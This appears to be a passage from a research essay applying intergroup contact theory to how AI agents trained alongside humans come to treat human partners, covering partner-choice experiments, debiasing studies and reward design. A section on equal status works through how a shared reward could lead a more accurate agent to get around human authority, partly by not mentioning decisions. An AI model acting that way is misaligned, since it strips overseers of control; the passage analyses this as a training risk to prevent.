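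The formula for leaving defectors starts with *kR*, the score an agent would earn with perfect knowledge, and subtracts *R* − *S*, or 3 points, for each defector the agent meets. With ρ = 0.5, the chance of meeting a defector in the first round is 1/2, the chance of meeting another in the second is 1/4, and so on. Over eight rounds these chances add up to 255/256, so the agent meets almost exactly one defector on average and scores about 3 points less than the maximum of 24.

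An agent gains more from paying attention to individuals in a longer game. Compared with going by color alone, watching everyone adds 1.5 points over two rounds and 10.5 over eight. The gain is much smaller when color is a good guide to conduct. If 90 percent of the partners of the preferred color cooperate, an agent that goes by color alone already earns 21.6 of a possible 24 points over eight rounds, and watching everyone raises that only to 23.7. So when color predicts conduct, an agent has a reason to use it and much less reason to learn about individuals.

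### The boat race

To see what learning agents do, the researchers turned the game into a video game. Six players stand on a riverbank with three two-seat boats, and apples on the far side provide reward. Before each race, the players can walk around and pick a boat and a partner. In the boat they can paddle, which is fast if both do it, or flail, which is slow but does not depend on the partner. Flailing also penalizes a partner who is paddling. Every player is purple or teal and wears a four-pixel badge that identifies it for the length of an episode. An agent can therefore respond to a player's color or keep track of individuals, though color is easier to see.

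Each learner trained in a community of 20 bots, which the researchers had trained to always paddle or always flail and then frozen. Ten bots were purple and ten teal, and ten paddled and ten flailed. The communities differed in how closely color matched behavior. In one, all the purple bots paddled and all the teal bots flailed. In another, five bots of each color paddled and five flailed, so color was uninformative. Eleven such communities covered the range from one extreme to the other, and every episode drew five bots from the learner's own community. The researchers trained 176 learners, with four network designs, two colors and either two or eight races per episode.

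Afterward each learner played 50 test episodes with bots it had never met, in a community where color and conduct were unrelated. Going by color no longer brought any advantage. The researchers counted how often the learner shared a boat with each of four kinds of bot: purple paddlers (PP), purple flailers (PF), teal paddlers (TP) and teal flailers (TF). They combined the counts into a discrimination index:

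*D* = |PP − TP| + |PF − TF| − |PP − PF| − |TP − TF|

The first two terms grow when the learner sorts by color, and the last two grow when it sorts by conduct. Suppose a learner rides 20 times with purple paddlers, 20 times with purple flailers, and 5 times with each kind of teal bot. Its index is 15 + 15 − 0 − 0 = 30. If it instead rides 20 times with each color of paddler and 5 times with each color of flailer, its index is −30. In the researchers' simulations, an agent that picked partners at random nearly always scored between −10 and 10, and one that chose them only by color scored between 28 and 48.

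Learners from strongly biased communities kept choosing by color, often about as consistently as the available boats allowed. They had formed an expectation about a group and applied it to strangers it did not fit. Learners from the unbiased community showed no color preference.

In between, the index rose roughly in a straight line with the bias of the training community, so each reduction in bias made the learners somewhat less discriminatory. The theory had predicted a jump instead. If purple bots are even slightly more likely to paddle, an agent without other information earns the most by always choosing purple, so a small reduction in bias should change nothing. The researchers suggest that the learners were hedging because the five bots drawn for an episode might not reflect the whole community.

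Repeated races and memory also helped. Half the learners had an LSTM, a network component that lets an agent carry information forward in time. In episodes of two races, the average index rose from 17.8 in the first race to 21.4 in the last for learners without memory, and fell from 17.8 to 14.1 for those with it. In episodes of eight races, it rose from 8.7 to 13.2 without memory and fell from 6.8 to 4.6 with it. But even learners with memory did not reliably ignore color. The researchers judged that all the designs behaved more like an agent that goes by color alone than like one that leaves defectors, although the learners could see both the badges and the rowing.

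### How close the boat race comes to contact

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe the straight-line response as compatible with the contact hypothesis, in which encounters that contradict a stereotype reduce prejudice. The comparison holds for that one process, since agents that met more counterexamples in training discriminated less, even against bots they had not met.

The experiment differs from intergroup contact in other ways. The researchers varied what the learners' encounters taught them, but every community was half purple and half teal, so the mix of potential partners stayed the same. They also trained each learner from scratch in a single community, with only bots as partners. They did not test whether an agent that already discriminated would recover after moving to an unbiased community, which would be closer to what Allport had in mind.

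The result suggests that the composition of a mixed training population matters more than the number of humans in it. Suppose 80 percent of the AI partners do their share of a task and only 40 percent of the human partners do. An agent that can tell the two apart would probably learn to pass over humans, including the reliable ones, which is a treatment gap. Adding more humans drawn in the same way would confirm the agent's expectation that humans are less reliable. Choosing partners so that partner type no longer predicts conduct should weaken that expectation, although this is harder when humans and AIs differ in capability.

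### Partners who adapt, and partners nobody tries

The bots in the boat race were frozen, so a learner's expectations could not affect how they behaved. But people respond to what others expect of them. In an experiment by Skrypnek and Snyder, male and female students divided stereotypically masculine and feminine tasks without seeing each other. Men gave more of the masculine tasks to partners they believed to be male. When women who had been mistaken for men later chose for themselves, they also took on more masculine tasks.

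Gelpí, Tang and colleagues reproduced this kind of loop with learning agents in *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations* (2024). Each agent was good at either chopping wood or mining stone, and sold what it collected to a buyer, a separate network that had to guess what the agent was about to sell. A wrong guess cancelled the sale. When an agent's identity code gave no clue to its skill, the buyer learned the agents one by one and its guesses matched their skills 95 percent of the time, so it had enough memory to track them individually.

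The researchers then gave the agents codes that revealed their group, and made most members of each group good at the same task. The buyer came to expect the majority's product from everyone in the group. Miners in a group made up mostly of woodcutters increasingly chopped and sold wood, though they were bad at it, because that was what the buyer would accept. The pattern grew stronger as new agents gradually replaced the old ones. Human participants in a similar task developed a comparable feedback loop, whether or not they approved of social hierarchy.

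Training with live humans could produce the same loop. If an agent expects people to approve its plans and rarely waits for their suggestions, people may stop making suggestions. The agent's expectation would then be accurate. A treatment gap calculated for partners who behave alike could fail to show the harm, because the agent would already have changed how its human partners behave.

False expectations can also survive because an agent stops testing them. A program might hire from two groups whose members each succeed half the time. It tries one worker from each group, then always hires from the group with the better average. Half the time, one of these first two workers succeeds and the other fails. The program then never again hires from the group whose worker failed, so it can't correct the low estimate it formed from that single failure.

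Language models can develop a similar bias. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models assign tasks to members of invented groups that did not differ. The models still gave different groups different tasks, and did this less fairly than human participants. Wu and colleagues report that newer and larger models were worse, and connect such biases to the trade-off between trying new options and sticking with one that has worked.

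A known remedy for this problem in training is to assign the agent's partners instead of letting it choose them. In Overcooked, random draws determine the agent's partners, so it has no more say over them than the white sailors had over their crewmates. An agent that picks its own partners may come out of a mixed population knowing no more about humans than it did at the start.

Unlike the boat-race learners, a language model starts with expectations from the text it was trained on. *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) reports that models given short descriptions of people, with no mention of qualifications, still strongly associated the job of data scientist with a 28-year-old man who wore glasses. When workers were identified only by number, these associations nearly disappeared, but new stereotypes emerged during the simulated work. Contact would therefore have to correct a language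 model's old expectations without creating new ones.

### When discrimination stops paying

Contact might reduce discrimination even among agents that learn nothing about each other. In *Modeling Prejudice Reduction*, Grim, Selinger and colleagues (2005) simulated a society on a 64-by-64 grid of cells. Each cell has a fixed color, red or green, and plays 200 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with each of its eight neighbors. In each round, two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one side cooperates, it gets nothing and the defector gets 5. After 200 rounds, a cell adopts the strategy of its highest-scoring neighbor if that neighbor has outscored it.

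Two of the nine strategies end up mattering. An agent playing tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move, whatever the partner's color. An agent playing the prejudiced version does this only with partners of its own color and always defects against partners of the other color.

When the researchers put all the red cells on one side and all the green cells on the other, prejudiced tit for tat came to occupy about half the grid, 40 percent in some runs and 60 percent in others. When they scattered the colors at random, it almost vanished, surviving only in small patches where cells of one color happened to cluster. It also lost out when the researchers mixed the colors on a grid it already dominated.

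The scores explain why. Over 200 rounds, color-blind tit for tat earns 600 points with every kind of neighbor except prejudiced cells of the other color, with which it earns 199. The prejudiced strategy earns 600 with any neighbor of its own color, but only 204 with color-blind cells of the other color and 200 with prejudiced ones. If all four kinds of neighbor are equally common, the color-blind strategy averages about 500 points per neighbor and the prejudiced one 401. In a segregated grid, cells away from the border never meet the other color, so the two strategies score the same there and neither drives out the other.

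Grim and colleagues conclude that some of the effect of contact may not require friendship, empathy or even learning about the out-group. Discrimination becomes a disadvantage when groups mix, and successful behavior spreads by imitation. This mechanism applies fairly well to AI, because developers also compare versions of an agent and keep those that score best.

However, mixing discourages discrimination in this model only if partners retaliate. A prejudiced cell takes 5 points from a tit-for-tat neighbor in the first round, but then gets 1 point a round because the neighbor stops cooperating. Against a neighbor that always cooperates, it would collect 1,000 points instead of the 600 it could earn by cooperating. Human users who keep helping an agent that exploits them would be in that neighbor's position, so mixing would reward the agent's discrimination. The model also gives all cells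 the same payoffs, so equal standing is built in.

In a larger version with 64 strategies, cells in the segregated grid cooperated with their own color but followed many different rules with the other, from constant defection to constant cooperation. Since they almost never met the other color, the rule made no difference to their scores. In this model, segregation preserves unequal treatment, whether hostile or generous, and mixing usually removes it. Grim and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not explain why real prejudice tends to be hostile, which is another of its limits.

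### Training on the right answers

The most direct attempt to apply contact theory to language models used text alone. Raj, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bias, Building Bridges*, wrote 108,000 sets of prompts about some 600 descriptions of people, such as "deaf" or an age group. Each set has three versions. The first only asks a question, for example whether the speaker should collaborate with deaf students on a project. In the second, the speaker first mentions always having been in class with deaf students and admiring their dedication. In the third, the speaker mentions having found them distracting.

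Raj and colleagues counted an answer as biased if it favored avoiding the group and as unbiased if it favored engaging with the group. On yes-or-no questions, Meta's LLaMA 2 gave biased answers to 27 percent of the prompts without contact, 19 percent of those with a good experience and 38 percent of those with a bad one. Two other models showed the same pattern. The researchers concluded that the models' responses fit the contact hypothesis.

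A simpler explanation is that the models inferred the answer from the prompt. Someone who admires their deaf classmates probably does want to work with them, and a model can infer this without any change in its biases about deaf people. The results were also less clear when the models had to choose between "likely" and "unlikely" or between "mostly" and "rarely", because the share of biased answers stayed close to 50 percent in nearly every condition. Half the prompts ask about a friendly act and half about an unfriendly one, so a model that always answered "likely" would score exactly 50 percent, whatever its biases.

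The researchers then tuned LLaMA 2 on prompts paired with the unbiased answer, a method they call Social Contact Debiasing. In one test, the share of biased answers fell from 41.6 to 2.4 percent. Tuning on prompts about schools and workplaces also nearly eliminated biased answers about health care and community life. The debiasing did not always transfer, however. After tuning on yes-or-no questions, the model still gave biased answers to about half of the "mostly" or "rarely" questions that mentioned an experience with the group.

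The untuned model answered 36 percent of the questions correctly on BBQ, a separate test of social bias, and the eight tuned versions scored between 39 and 44 percent. But all eight did slightly worse than the untuned model on questions about disability, even though disability was one of the prompts' topics.

This is a reasonable way to change a model's answers, but it isn't contact, because the model never deals with a partner whose conduct could surprise it. It is given the desired answer and learns to produce it. The answer is always that the speaker should collaborate, whether the prompt describes a good experience, a bad one or none, so the tuning teaches the model to ignore the sentences that simulate contact. To attribute the improvement to contact, the researchers would have to tune another copy on the same answers with those sentences removed from the prompts, and none of their eight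 settings does this.

When a developer can write down the right answer in advance, tuning the agent on that answer is quicker than arranging encounters. Contact would be more useful when nobody can, for instance when an agent has to judge midway through a long project whether to follow a particular colleague's advice.

### What carries over to agents

Contact can correct a learning agent's false expectations, as it can a person's, if the agent meets partners who contradict them and those partners are common enough to affect its reward. The boat race shows this in a limited form. In people, this correction seems to be a minor part of what contact does, since knowledge accounts for only about 6 percent of the association between contact and reduced prejudice. Effect sizes from human studies are therefore a poor guide to agents. An agent lacks the mechanisms through which contact seems to work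 best in people, but it may also lack some of the habits that lead people to dismiss a counterexample as an exception.

Anxiety has no established counterpart in learning agents. An agent that has done badly with humans may avoid them, which can look like nervousness, but a low estimate of the reward from working with them is enough to explain it. In people, anxiety can spoil a meeting even when neither side is prejudiced. To show something similar in an agent, researchers would have to find an internal state that fades with contact and affects how the agent treats humans even when it expects the same reward from them as from AIs.

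Empathy has at best a partial equivalent in a learning agent. An agent can learn to predict what a partner will do next, which resembles taking the partner's perspective, but the same prediction would help it exploit that partner. The agent's reward determines whether it benefits from the partner's success.

For a learning agent, the nearest thing to friendship is a record of which partners have been reliable. In the boat race, learners with memory could use badges to return to a partner who had paddled. In the theoretical model in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Neirotti, Citton and Vicente, 2026), each agent keeps a running estimate of how much it trusts every other agent. Friendship as Pettigrew describes it also involves confiding in each other and spending time together in many settings. Common training methods don't allow for this. The boat-race badges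 change after every episode, and partners in Overcooked are anonymous.

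## Equal status when one partner is far more capable

Equal status is the hardest of Allport's conditions to carry over to AI. An agent that plans delivery routes or repairs software may be much better at it than the person it works with, and the gap tends to widen as agents improve. In the boat race, the learners' color preference did not fit the bots they met in the test, but an agent that expects less from human partners may be right, and contact can't correct an accurate opinion. Developers usually cannot equalize capability, so the condition can be useful in training only if they equalize how much each partner's contribution counts.

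### What "equal status" can mean

Equal status can mean that two partners are equally good at the task, that they have equal weight in the joint decision, or that they have equal standing outside the task, such as similar incomes and legal rights. Allport required equality only within the situation, which is closest to equal weight in the decision.

| Kind of equality | Example between people | Between a human and an AI agent | What a developer can do |
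|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Two chess players with the same rating | Rare, and often temporary | Choose tasks where the gap is small |
| Weight in the joint decision | Two committee members with one vote each | Possible wherever partners decide together | Write it into the rules of the task |
| Standing outside the task | Two neighbors with similar jobs and the same rights | People own agents, modify them and switch them off | Very little |

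A rule that everyone has a say does not guarantee that every view gets equal weight, because rank still affects whose view prevails. In 1954 the psychologist E. Paul Torrance reported that in B-26 bomber crews, pilots had more influence over decisions than navigators, and navigators more than gunners. This was true even when the pilot was wrong and the problem had little to do with flying.

Researchers disagree about how much status outside the contact situation matters. Pettigrew cites a study by Jackman and Crane, who found negative effects from contact with out-group members of lower status. But Patchen found that in racially mixed high schools, the status students arrived with mattered less than their status within the situation. A 1992 meta-analysis by Brian Mullen and colleagues found that favoritism toward one's own group rose with status in laboratory groups but fell with status in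 field studies of real groups.

Some critics of contact research, including John Dixon, Kevin Durrheim and Colin Tredoux, argue that it neglects inequality in the wider society. If they are right, equal treatment during a task can achieve little while the groups remain unequal elsewhere. That would be a problem for the AI analogy, since no training task can give people and agents the same standing in the world.

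### Whose answers count

Brown (2011) explains in *Prejudice* that equal status matters because many stereotypes are about ability, and people who meet an out-group only in subordinate roles see nothing to contradict them. White people in the American South had plenty of contact with Black people who worked as their nannies, cooks and doormen, but remained prejudiced. A classmate from the out-group, or a colleague in the same job, shows every day that the stereotype is false.

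This explanation assumes that the two groups are about equally able, so that equal roles show people that the stereotype of incompetence is wrong. If one partner really is much weaker, equal roles could make the weakness more obvious.

In an experiment in Mexico that Lowe describes, Greene and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of giving partners equal weight. They paired supporters of the governing party with non-supporters. Each pair chatted online for about ten minutes, answering trivia questions and discussing whether Mexicans care more about friendship or professional success. In the equal version, both partners' answers counted toward the pair's reward. In the unequal version, only the answers of a randomly chosen leader counted. The other partner could still try to persuade the leader, and the researchers encouraged the leader to listen. A control group did the tasks alone.

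Both versions immediately made people behave more tolerantly toward supporters of the other side. By the follow-up survey, planned for two to six weeks later, only the equal version still had an effect. Lowe suggests that the conditions of contact may matter more for how long an effect lasts than for its initial size.

Since the leaders were chosen by lot, they were no better at trivia on average than their partners, so the difference came from weight, not capability. This was a single experiment with a short task, and it provides little evidence about partners who differ greatly in skill. Still, it gives a practical reason to measure an agent's treatment gap more than once. A test at the end of training might show no difference between the equal and unequal versions, even if the improvement in one of them disappears after further training on other tasks.

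Sorting pupils by ability can undo equal status in schools. Janet Schofield and Andrew Sagar observed an American school that had opened with Allport's conditions in mind. Its seventh graders learned in mixed-ability classes. In eighth grade, the school divided pupils by ability, which put a disproportionate number of white pupils in the accelerated classes and more Black pupils in the regular ones. According to Brown, the researchers recorded lunch seating over four months and found that Black and white seventh graders increasingly sat together, but eighth graders did not.

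The two grades also differed in age, and nobody assigned pupils to them at random, so ability grouping may not be the only cause. But a developer could easily create a similar arrangement by giving hard episodes to AI partners and easy ones to people. This might use everyone's time well, but it would also teach the agent to associate humans with unimportant work.

### Less competent teammates

In what Brown calls perhaps the definitive study of equal status, Blanchard, Weigel and Cook (1975) had white American airmen play a management game with two other men, one white and one Black, who were secretly working for the researchers. The researchers varied whether the Black teammate appeared less able than the participant, equally able or more able. At the end, they announced that the team had done well or badly compared with others.

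The airmen liked the Black teammate less when he seemed less able than they were. But they liked him better when the team had succeeded, whatever his own ability, so a good team result made up for some of the effect of a weak performance.

The study measured how much the airmen liked one man after one game, not their attitude toward Black people in general. The researchers could also announce success regardless of how anyone had played, whereas in training a weaker partner usually makes success less likely, so the agent encounters low ability and bad results together. Choosing tasks that a mixed team can usually complete would at least avoid linking human partners with failure.

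Another approach is to give the lower-status group a real advantage before the joint work begins. *Modification of Interracial Interaction Disability* (Cohen and Roper, 1972) describes an experiment with junior high school boys in mixed groups of four, some Black and some white. Earlier research had shown that the white boys in such groups tended to be much more active and influential. The researchers first trained the Black boys to be highly competent at two tasks. Then all the boys played a different game while the researchers measured who took part and who influenced the decisions.

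Even when the Black boys were good at the earlier tasks, the white boys dominated the new game unless the experiment had also changed what both groups expected of the Black boys. The boys played on nearly equal terms when the Black boys had taught the white boys. The treatment worked best when the researchers also explained how the earlier tasks were relevant to the new game.

For an agent, the closest equivalent would be to begin training with tasks that a person understands and the agent does not, so that the agent earns reward by following the person's instructions. Nobody appears to have tested whether this changes how an agent treats people once it outperforms them. The experiment also suggests that the human partners need preparation, because people who assume that the AI knows best may not share information that only they have.

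### Which side changes

Contact affects the stronger side more than the weaker side. *Relationships Between Intergroup Contact and Prejudice Among Minority and Majority Status Groups* (Tropp and Pettigrew, 2005) used data from the same large collection of studies as the 2006 review. The correlation between contact and prejudice was −.23 in majority groups and −.18 in minority groups, equivalent to differences of about 0.47 and 0.37 standard deviations. Allport's conditions predicted a stronger correlation only in the majority groups.

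Tropp and Pettigrew suggest that members of a majority mainly worry about appearing prejudiced, and a friendly meeting relieves that worry. Members of a minority may have less reason to change their minds after such a meeting, because it does nothing about the discrimination they face elsewhere.

*The Contact Hypothesis Revisited* describes two experiments, one with Black and white Americans and the other with Muslims and Christians in Lebanon. Friendly contact improved the attitudes people stated openly, as in most studies. The researchers also measured implicit prejudice, which psychologists infer from indirect signs such as reaction times. Contact reduced it only among Black Americans and Lebanese Muslims, the lower-status group in each pair.

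An AI agent is often more capable than the people it works with but has less authority, since they can overrule it or shut it down. This makes it hard to predict how contact would affect the agent by asking whether it resembles the stronger or the weaker group. The difference between stated and implicit attitudes is also a reason to measure the agent's conduct directly, because a language model could give fairer answers about humans after training without treating them any better in a task.

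### Disabled, ill and elderly people

Contact researchers have also studied groups that many people regard as less capable. Pettigrew and Tropp give separate results for several of them:

| Group that people had contact with | Samples | Correlation with prejudice | Approximate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay men and lesbians | 42 | −.271 | 0.56σ |
| People with physical disabilities | 93 | −.243 | 0.50σ |
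| Racial and ethnic groups | 362 | −.214 | 0.44σ |
| People with mental disabilities | 40 | −.207 | 0.42σ |
| People with mental illnesses | 66 | −.184 | 0.37σ |
| Elderly people | 54 | −.181 | 0.37σ |

These groups are not uniformly less capable. A programmer who uses a wheelchair may be the best on the team, and many people in their seventies do their jobs as well as anyone. The studies measured attitudes toward each group, not its members' performance, so the table cannot show what happens when a difference in capability is real. Contact was still associated with lower prejudice toward groups with a reputation for being less able, though the correlation was somewhat weaker for mentally ill and elderly people than for the other groups.

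Programs designed to meet Allport's conditions seemed to matter more for groups not defined by race or ethnicity. For those groups, the average correlation between contact and prejudice was −.299 in such programs and −.194 without them. For racial and ethnic groups, the figures were −.262 and −.210, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the first comparison also includes gay men and lesbians, so beliefs about capability are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

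Brown describes two school studies that come closer to a real gap in ability. In the first, Armstrong and colleagues randomly chose pupils to work for four weeks in a group with a classmate who had a learning disability. The teacher praised each group as a whole for finishing its assignments. Other pupils worked alone and were praised individually. Afterward, the pupils who had worked in groups thought more highly of their disabled classmates' intelligence than the other pupils did. Both disabled and non-disabled pupils also completed more assignments in the groups.

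In the second study, Pam Maras and Rupert Brown followed an exchange between an ordinary primary school and a school for children with very severe learning disabilities. Some of the disabled children could hardly move or speak. Randomly selected pupils from the primary school spent part of each week working with one of the disabled children on carefully planned activities. Over three months, these pupils became keener to play with disabled children they knew only from photographs. That interest tended to decline among pupils outside the exchange.

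So people can come to value partners who are much less able at many tasks. But these pupils lost nothing when their partner was slow. Adults had planned the activities for both children, and nobody scored the pairs against faster ones. An agent in training usually has a score to maximize, and a weaker partner can lower it.

### When the low expectation is accurate

A made-up example shows the problem. A task pays 10 points if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. With an AI partner it succeeds 90 percent of the time, and with a human partner 60 percent. An agent that is free to choose can expect

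0.9 × 10 = 9 points with an AI partner, and

0.6 × 10 = 6 points with a human partner.

The agent will learn to choose AI partners, and more experience with humans will only make it more certain of that choice. The standard error of its estimate of humans' value falls from about 1.5 points after 10 episodes with them to about 0.15 after 1,000, while the estimate stays close to 6.

This preference alone is not a treatment gap, because the two kinds of partner do not perform equally well. A gap appears if the humans differ in skill. Suppose half of them succeed 90 percent of the time and the other half 30 percent, which again averages 60. An agent that judges partners only by type will pass over the skilled humans, although they would earn it as much as an AI partner would. Learning to judge individuals would reduce this statistical discrimination. If every human succeeds 60 percent of the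 time, however, the agent has no mistake to correct.

The developer could add weaker AI partners until AI partners as a group also succeed 60 percent of the time on average, so that partner type no longer predicts success. But the difference would return as soon as the agent met stronger AI partners after training, and it might then learn to avoid humans.

### Assigning the partner

A developer can assign partners at random instead of letting the agent choose. The agent then has to work with people and has a reason to get better at it. If patient explanations would raise the success rate with human partners from 60 to 75 percent, learning to give them would add 1.5 points per episode with a human. An agent that can always switch to an AI partner for 9 points would gain nothing from learning this skill.

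But an agent can share a task with a person and still ignore them. Suppose the agent succeeds 70 percent of the time when it does everything itself, which earns it an average of 7 points, compared with 6 when the two work together as they do now. It may settle into taking over, with no real contact with the person, before it discovers that explaining things would earn 7.5.

Assignment guarantees that the human and the agent will meet, but the rules and rewards of the task determine whether the agent has any reason to give weight to the human's opinion.

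### Giving the human something the agent needs

A task can give the agent that reason if the human has information the agent lacks. Suppose the agent books travel for someone, and only that person knows which dates are possible. The agent would score 3 points on average by guessing and 6 by asking. Switching to another AI partner would not help, because that partner would not have the dates either.

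Asking takes time, which may also reduce the reward. If the cost is *c* points, the agent should ask whenever

6 − *c* > 3

that is, whenever asking costs less than 3 points. A person who takes too long to reply can therefore lose their influence even though they have essential information. The developer may need to keep the cost of waiting low during training, or an agent that is used to fast AI partners will learn to guess.

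People have used this approach in classrooms for decades. In Aronson's jigsaw method, even a weak pupil holds something the others need. Brown reports that Norman Miller and Gaye Davidson-Podgorny pooled studies of cooperative learning in 1987 and found that liking between ethnic groups increased more when pupils had specific roles. Some theorists recommend such roles to counter the expectation that minority pupils will have less to offer.

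AI researchers could use an existing map task to study cooperation in which a more capable partner still depends on the other. *Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used the task to record how 25 pairs of people cooperate. The guide had a map with landmarks and a route, while the follower had only the landmarks and had to draw the route from the guide's messages. Even a follower who was much better at drawing would depend on the guide. In some sessions, the guide could not see the drawing, so each partner knew something the other did not. Pairs exchanged about 83 messages on average in those sessions, compared with about 65 when the guide could see the drawing. The number varied so widely between pairs that the difference may be due to chance, but it is consistent with people talking more when they need each other's information.

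A developer could give a human the guide's map and train an agent as the follower. Chen and colleagues instead collected data on human pairs because, in their view, language-model agents mostly carry out instructions and rarely act as equal collaborators who try to work out what a partner intends. They also tested six language models on predicting what the participants would do next and what they were thinking, and found that the models had limited ability to infer people's reasoning. This limitation matters for the remedy because an agent has to notice that a person knows something useful before it can decide to ask.

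The human's advantage may not last. If the agent remembers the traveler's earlier trips, its guesses will improve, and once guessing earns 6 points, the agent has no reason to ask. The agent may also learn to value people only as sources of information. It could ask for the dates but ignore the traveler's opinion of the airline. To give people a larger role, the task would have to depend on their judgment in several places, including some where the agent cannot easily guess the answer.

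### Comparing humans with humans

The developer can also change how the program calculates the reward. It can subtract the average for the partner's type, so that the agent's result with a human counts relative to other results with humans:

adjusted reward = reward − average reward for that partner type

In the example, the averages are 9 for AI partners and 6 for humans.

| Partner | Adjusted reward for success | Adjusted reward for failure | Expected adjusted reward |
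|---|---|---|---|
| Typical AI, succeeds 90% of the time | 10 − 9 = +1 | 0 − 9 = −9 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 |
| Typical human, succeeds 60% of the time | 10 − 6 = +4 | 0 − 6 = −6 | 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0 |
| Skilled human, succeeds 90% of the time | 10 − 6 = +4 | 0 − 6 = −6 | 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = +3 |

The agent now expects the same from a typical human as from a typical AI, so it has no reason to avoid humans as a group. But in the last row, a skilled human performs exactly as well as a typical AI and is worth 3 points more to the agent. Equalizing the averages therefore favors humans over AIs that behave the same way. Some developers may want this unequal treatment.

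The correction matters only if the agent can choose its partners. Once it has a partner, the subtracted average is fixed, so an action that raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points is worth one extra point with or without the correction. The method therefore would not stop an agent from ignoring a human it has been assigned to.

Subtracting the right average also requires a label for each partner. In an online game, that means asking players whether they are human and either trusting or checking their answers. If the agent can also see the label, it can easily use it to treat humans differently.

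If the program keeps updating the averages, an agent that neglects humans until the average falls from 6 to 4 would no longer lose anything for neglecting them, because 4 points would have become normal. The developer can prevent this by fixing the averages in advance, for example from games between people and a competent earlier agent.

The most promising of these methods seems to be random assignment combined with information that only the human has. The agent has to work with people and gets more reward by listening to them, and the developer doesn't have to pretend that the two are equally capable. Support for this method comes from arithmetic and studies of people, since nobody appears to have compared the methods in a mixed training population.

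### Should humans have equal status at all?

Many people want humans to stay in charge of AI agents rather than be their equals. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, puts human control ahead of completing tasks and requires models to accept being shut down. If status includes who decides and who defers, such rules make it unequal by design. Contact theory would then seem to require an equal status that developers should refuse to provide.

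One reply is that a person can have the final say without their contribution counting for more than their partner's. A surgeon knows much more about an operation than the patient does, but the patient decides whether to have it. The surgeon's knowledge and the patient's wishes both shape the decision, and neither can replace the other. An agent could work with people in the same way, contributing what it knows while they decide what they want and when to stop.

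Unequal authority may also do less harm between humans and AI agents than it did in the cases Brown describes. In those cases, the out-group held the subordinate roles, which seemed to confirm that its members were inferior. For an agent, humans are the out-group, and they hold the senior role. People can come to accept an out-group's authority. White police officers in Philadelphia who had worked with Black colleagues objected less to taking orders from Black officers, according to a study Pettigrew cites. But that finding concerns qualified officers, and the difficult case for AI is a person who has authority over a task the agent does better.

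The Mexican experiment gives some reason for doubt. In its unequal version, the follower could contribute by persuading the leader, and the effect still did not last. However, the leader had all the authority, and only the leader's answers counted. To test the reply, researchers would need a version in which both partners' answers count but one can overrule the other.

The reply works when the partners contribute different things. It fails when they answer the same question and disagree. Suppose, again as an illustration, that an agent and a human each give a yes-or-no answer. The agent is right 90 percent of the time and the human 60 percent, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree in 42 percent of cases, and the share of correct joint answers depends on who settles the disagreement:

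| Who settles a disagreement | Correct joint answers |
|---|---|
| The agent | 90% |
| A coin toss, which gives both answers equal weight | 75% |
| The human | 60% |

Here, giving both partners equal weight lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points compared with letting the agent decide, and giving the human authority lowers it by 30. When the human overrules the agent, the agent is right about six times out of seven. If a correct answer earns 10 points, the agent's expected reward in a disagreement is 8.6 points for insisting on its own answer and 1.4 for giving in. A shared reward for correct answers would therefore train the agent to get around human authority where it can, perhaps by not mentioning that there is a decision to make.

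To prevent this, the developer would have to subtract more than 7.1 points whenever the agent overrides the human. If the agent were right 99 percent of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 9.7 points. The penalty needed to make the agent defer therefore grows as the agent improves. Microsoft's draft avoids this calculation by requiring a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, which amounts to a penalty larger than any reward for the task.

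Such a penalty can make the agent obey, but it doesn't improve the agent's opinion of human judgment. Given these numbers, a low opinion would be accurate. An agent trained this way might defer to people wherever the penalty applies and ignore them everywhere else. A developer can reduce the conflict by deciding who is the authority on which questions. A traveler who wants to avoid night flights is the best authority on that preference, so the agent loses nothing by deferring to them. If the same traveler insists that a 20-minute connection is long enough, the agent should say that it probably isn't and book the flight anyway if they still want it.

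## Common goals and cooperation as matters of reward and task design

Common goals and cooperation are easier to build into training than equal status. The developer chooses the reward, which determines whether an agent and its partner have the same goal, and designs the task, which determines whether they need each other to reach it. A common goal does not guarantee cooperation. For example, players on a soccer team can all want to win but still compete for starting places.

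Research on people suggests that needing each other matters a good deal. AI training often supplies only the shared reward.

### Goals that neither group can reach alone

*Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* (Sherif, 1958) describes an experiment at a boys' summer camp in 1954. The boys were about eleven or twelve and had not met before. The researchers formed them into two groups and had the groups compete for prizes. Soon the groups were calling each other names and raiding each other's cabins.

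Pleasant contact did not help. When the groups ate in the same dining room or watched a movie together, they insulted each other. The researchers then arranged problems that the groups had to solve together. The boys had to deal with a water shortage, pool their resources to get a film they wanted, and repair the only vehicle that could fetch food when everyone was hungry. Sherif called these superordinate goals, meaning goals that both groups badly want and neither can reach alone. Hostility declined over the series of tasks, and more boys chose friends from the other group.

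All the boys went through the stages in the same order, so some of the hostility may have faded because the tournament was over. But the experiment shows why meeting another group is different from working with it on a joint task.

### Cricket teams and bakery lines

In a 2021 paper, Lowe directly compared cooperation with competition in an experiment. Men from different castes in India played in month-long cricket leagues, and Lowe randomly assigned their teammates and opponents. Teammates had a common goal because they won or lost together. Men with teammates from other castes made more friends across caste lines and favored their own caste less. Playing against men from other castes had no such benefit and in some respects reduced contact between castes.

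Ghosh (2023), in *Religious Divisions and Production Technology*, randomly assigned 586 men at a bakery plant in West Bengal to mixed teams of Hindus and Muslims or to Hindu-only teams for four months. Jobs at the plant differed in how much coworkers depended on each other. Some require constant coordination. On a fast conveyor belt, each worker picks up every second or third piece, and if one can't keep up, the machine has to slow down for everyone. Other jobs need less coordination, such as those in the mixing room, where one man weighs the ingredients while another arranges the flour buckets. Research assistants with stopwatches found that workers depended on each other at least 90% of the time in the first kind of job, compared with about 20% in the second.

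The plant paid a flat monthly wage, so a good day for the team did not raise anyone's pay. The workers depended on each other because of the task.

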